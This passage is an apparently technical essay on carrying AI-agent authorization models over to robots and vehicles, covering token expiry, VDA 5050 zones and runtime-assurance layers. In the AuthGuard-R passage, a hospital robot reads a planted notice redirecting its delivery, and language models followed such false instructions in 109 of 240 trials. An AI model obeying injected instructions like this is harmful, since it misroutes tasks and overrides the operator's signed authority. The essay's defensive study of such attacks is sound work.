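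Or's conservative rule is to authorize an action only if it would be safe in every state that fits the evidence. Suppose a robot measures 1.1 metres of clear floor. With a possible error of 0.1 metres, it has at least 1.0 metre and may continue. If dust on the scanner raises the possible error to 0.3 metres, the same reading means that only 0.8 metres are certain to be clear, which is too little for the robot's current speed. The check can then modify the request by slowing the robot to 1.0 metre per second rather than stopping it, because at that speed it needs only about 0.76 metres.

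This works only if the error estimate is right. In one case, an out-of-date map shows free space where a pallet now stands. The instruction is harmless, the planned route is sensible and the motor controller accepts the speed, so the robot drives on without raising an error. In the log, this approval would look the same as a correct one.

### Nine kilometres on a withdrawn permission

Online services often accept a token, a digital proof of permission, for several minutes without checking with its issuer again. If the issuer withdraws the permission just after issuing the token, the holder can keep using it until it expires. A car driving at 30 metres per second could travel 9 kilometres before a five-minute token expired.

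| Token lasts | Car at 30 m/s | Warehouse robot at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 km | 360 m |
| 30 seconds | 900 m | 36 m |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 6 m |
| 1 second | 30 m | 1.2 m |

These distances do not include braking. A token that expires sooner reduces them but makes the machine more dependent on its network. With a one-second token, a car that lost its signal in a tunnel would lose its permission within 30 metres. The issuer can also send a message that cancels the token at once, but that message would not reach a car in the tunnel.

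Warehouse robots have a partial solution. VDA 5050, a specification from the German carmakers' association VDA (2026), covers messages between mobile robots and the software that directs a fleet. The software divides a robot's route into a released part, which the robot may drive, and a planned part, which it may not drive yet. A robot that loses its connection continues to the end of the released part and stops.

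Because wireless messages may get lost, the fleet software cannot change the released part and has to assume that the robot has already driven it. The software can try to cancel the whole order, but this is also unreliable, according to the specification. Releasing short stretches is more dependable, and it limits permission by distance instead of time. If the software releases only ten metres, the robot can go no farther than that, however fast it drives. For a car, each released stretch would have to end somewhere it can safely stop.

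### Harm that nobody can undo

Wei and Xiong recognize that physical effects differ from changes to data, writing that "a wrong Permit moves a motor rather than a row". They sort effects into those that are trivial to reverse, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that are irreversible. They class both physical movement and disclosing information as irreversible. A standing permission cannot cover irreversible effects, which need fresh human approval and a separation of duties.

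Requiring a person to approve every action would make a robot useless if each motor command counted as an action. A robot that sends its motors ten commands a second would need 36,000 approvals an hour, more than anyone could consider. The rule is workable if a person approves a whole task, such as carrying one pallet through aisle 7 at limited speed, and the robot's controls enforce the limits.

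The classification is also too coarse. A robot that enters an empty aisle can back out, but if it crushes a worker's hand on the way in, backing out does not undo the injury. Whether a movement is reversible depends on who is nearby, so it can't be classified in advance by the type of action alone.

### Consequences that no contract can list

Wei and Xiong's effect contracts, which list everything a call to a service could do, have a similar problem. An engineer can work out much of the list for a mail service from its code, but the list for the command "drive forward two metres" depends on the robot's surroundings. The robot might block a fire exit, startle someone on a ladder, roll over a cable or injure a person.

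A contract that omits injury is incomplete, so the proof that the system stays within its authority no longer holds. But including injury would make the enforcement point block every movement, because no sensible grant will cover injury.

Enterprise authority models also may not account for changes in a robot's surroundings. Wei and Xiong tie each contract to one version of a service, so a software update invalidates the old contract. But a contract like this would stay valid when a wet floor doubles a robot's braking distance, because the software hasn't changed.

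Robot engineers avoid this problem by limiting quantities instead of listing outcomes, and effect contracts work for physical machines when they do the same. A contract could guarantee that robot 12 stays inside aisle 7, drives no faster than 1.2 metres per second and carries no more than 500 kilograms, all of which instruments can check. A safety engineer would still have to assess separately whether a robot within those limits is safe among people.

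### People without accounts and signs without signatures

Access control mainly protects a resource's owner from the person requesting access. A robot can also hurt people who are neither owner nor requester. A worker in its path has made no request and may have no account in the fleet software, and a visitor may not have a badge. The robot has to stop for both, so stopping cannot depend on who they are.

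On public roads, strangers can also give the machine orders. Wei and Xiong keep grants of authority separate from data by sending them over a signed channel, and prove that nothing in ordinary data, such as a document or an image, can widen what an agent may do. This is a strong defense against false instructions. But a green light, a temporary speed sign and a police officer's raised hand can all change what a car may do, and they usually reach it through a camera without a signature, so a car that accepted only signed orders would ignore the officer.

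A warehouse owner can require every instruction to a robot to come through the fleet software, but a robotaxi company cannot require the police to do the same. Separating authority from data therefore works on private sites but fails on public roads, at least until the authorities send their instructions digitally.

Requiring a named person's approval is a weaker safeguard for a moving machine than for office work. A workshop head can take an hour to approve an order for a belt, but the driver of a level 3 car may have ten seconds to take over. The car's records can show who was in the driver's seat but not whether that person was ready to drive. The three-position switch that a worker holds near a robot arm avoids this problem.

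### Permissions that include a fallback

Defenders of enterprise models can reasonably answer several of these objections by pointing out that usage control already rechecks conditions while access lasts, as in the earlier example of a crane in rising wind. However, usage control does not make the wind gauge more accurate or specify how to put down a suspended load.

A grant can specify what a robot does when it gets no answer. Under VDA 5050, a robot must request access before it enters an area called a release zone, and it stays out if the answer does not arrive in time. It must make this request even if the fleet software has already released a route through the zone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* makes the same point about software, where permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone else.

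The fleet software can give each permission an expiry time and extend it later. The definition of the zone also specifies what a robot does if its permission ends while it is inside:

| Setting | What the robot does | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stops and reports a critical error | A wide area where others can get past |
| Continue | Keeps following its route | A short crossing that it will soon leave |
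| Evacuate | Leaves the zone in a pre-planned way | A narrow aisle or an escape route |

If nobody chooses a setting, the robot stops. After revoking a permission, the fleet software must treat it as still valid until the robot confirms it received the message. This keeps the software from sending another robot into the aisle too soon.

VDA 5050 also has blocked zones, and a robot inside one must stop. Suppose a shift leader wants robot 12 out of aisle 7. If the leader revokes its access to the release zone, the robot can evacuate. If the leader marks the aisle as blocked instead, the robot stops where it is and obstructs the aisle.

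VDA 5050, which controls movement, is the closest existing match to an enterprise grant for a moving machine. However, it does not require signatures or specify cybersecurity measures, and VDA warns that it is not a safety standard. ROS 2 permission files are signed but do not control movement, so a warehouse that wants both signatures and movement control has to combine the two.

### A fast layer under a slow one

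The best answer to the remaining objections is to have different parts of the machine handle authorization and safety. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as an unverified high-performance controller paired with a simple, verifiable backup. A monitor switches to the backup when the machine approaches an unsafe region. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, calls a similar arrangement run-time assurance.

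The backup can do a different job from the main controller. For example, a language model might plan a route through the warehouse while the backup can only brake. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller's authority over the physical system "remains conditional on the runtime assurance mechanism".

The quality of the backup therefore determines how much freedom the main controller can have. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) study this for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their main controller may act freely only inside a certified region, a set of states from which the backup can bring the robot back safely. The robot chooses among several backups according to the situation, which enlarges the region. In their tests, this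 design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

The most an office agent may do depends on what its delegator may do, but for a physical machine it also depends on what the machine can recover from. The warehouse robot, for example, needs 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. With brakes twice as strong, it would need about 0.73 metres and could keep that speed with only 0.8 metres of clear floor.

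Physical machines need authorization checks as well as a safety layer, because a movement can be safe and still be unauthorized. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters check for collisions or road boundaries, but not whether a command will later take the vehicle into a restricted region or use up the budget it needs to finish its trip.

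*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes two independent checks, one for safety and one for authorization, for robots that use a language model to plan. The robot acts only if both checks accept. In one example, an operator authorizes a hospital robot to take medicine to station 101, but on the way the robot reads a notice telling it to deliver to station 103 instead. The new route is safe, so a safety check would accept it. The authorization check rejects the route because it doesn't match the signed record of the task.

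In 240 trials, two language models followed a false instruction 109 times, and the authorization check rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary and have not yet run the larger evaluation they plan with robot software and simulators. The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the check compares each action with fixed fields in the signed task. It cannot tell whether the task itself was right. If station 101 really has closed, the robot cannot deliver the medicine until somebody issues a new signed task.

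The two layers also have to be independent in practice. If both rely on the same scanner, a dirty lens can make both fail. The fast layer can't depend on a distant server either. Wei and Xiong say a model that ends in the cloud "has stopped exactly where the effects began", so they want an enforcement point on the device itself.

### One request from start to finish

Robot 12's trip through aisle 7 could involve four layers:

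| Layer | Typical response time | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Company approval | Weeks | Whether the robot may ever use the aisle |
| Fleet software | Seconds | Whether it may enter now |
| Authorization check on the robot | Tenths of a second | Whether the planned movement fits its task |
| Safety controller | Hundredths of a second | Whether it must slow down or stop |

Suppose the aisle is 30 metres long and the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second, so the trip should take 25 seconds. The fleet software gives it permission for 40 seconds and has set the zone to "evacuate". Ignoring the time for braking and speeding up, the trip might go like this:

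1. **0 seconds.** The authorization check confirms that the pallet, route and speed match the task, and the robot enters.
2. **10 seconds.** The robot has driven 12 metres when a worker steps out between the shelves. The safety controller stops it without asking any other layer.
3. **30 seconds.** The worker leaves, and the robot drives on.
4. **35 seconds.** A shift leader hears about a spill and revokes the permission. The robot is 18 metres into the aisle, and the metal shelves block the message. The fleet software gets no confirmation, so it keeps other robots out.
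5. **40 seconds.** The permission expires. The robot is now 24 metres into the aisle and starts to evacuate. The safety controller can still stop it.
6. **45 seconds.** The robot leaves at the far end, regains its connection and reports that it is out.

The shift leader's order took effect five seconds late, but the delay did not endanger the worker, because the safety controller did not depend on the order. When the message failed, the expiry time kept the robot from continuing its normal work in a closed aisle.

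A fallback in a grant is better than none, but it may be the wrong one for a particular emergency. Somebody chose "evacuate" months earlier without knowing where the spill would be. If it is at the far end of the aisle, evacuating takes the robot through it, and a laser scanner may not detect a thin layer of oil.

### Operating limits for software agents

Enterprise authority models can also borrow from those for physical machines. The operating context and prohibited actions in the World Economic Forum's profile resemble an ODD for software, but they are mostly categories, without measurable limits such as a maximum rainfall.

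Shajari's scheme, which ties a trading agent's authority to tested conditions, comes closer. With similar limits, the spare-parts agent from an earlier section might place orders only while its stock data are less than an hour old and the supplier's website has the same layout as during testing. Outside these limits, it could still draft orders for a person to place.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) borrows from runtime assurance to protect a company's cloud systems. Any change an AI agent proposes must pass a gate before it takes effect. Guarding a vehicle is harder in that a moving car can't wait for approval, as a proposed change can. But the check itself is harder for cloud systems, because judging whether a change is a mistake requires understanding its purpose, while a vehicle's safety controller can compare a speed with a limit. The gate can reliably enforce the procedure, but the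 judgment it relies on is probabilistic.

Software agents also need something like a minimal risk condition. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases can leave both unusable, much as a car that stops in a live lane can create a hazard. The agent's owner should decide in advance when it can safely stop, for example after it has finished the current batch and confirmed that the old database still works.
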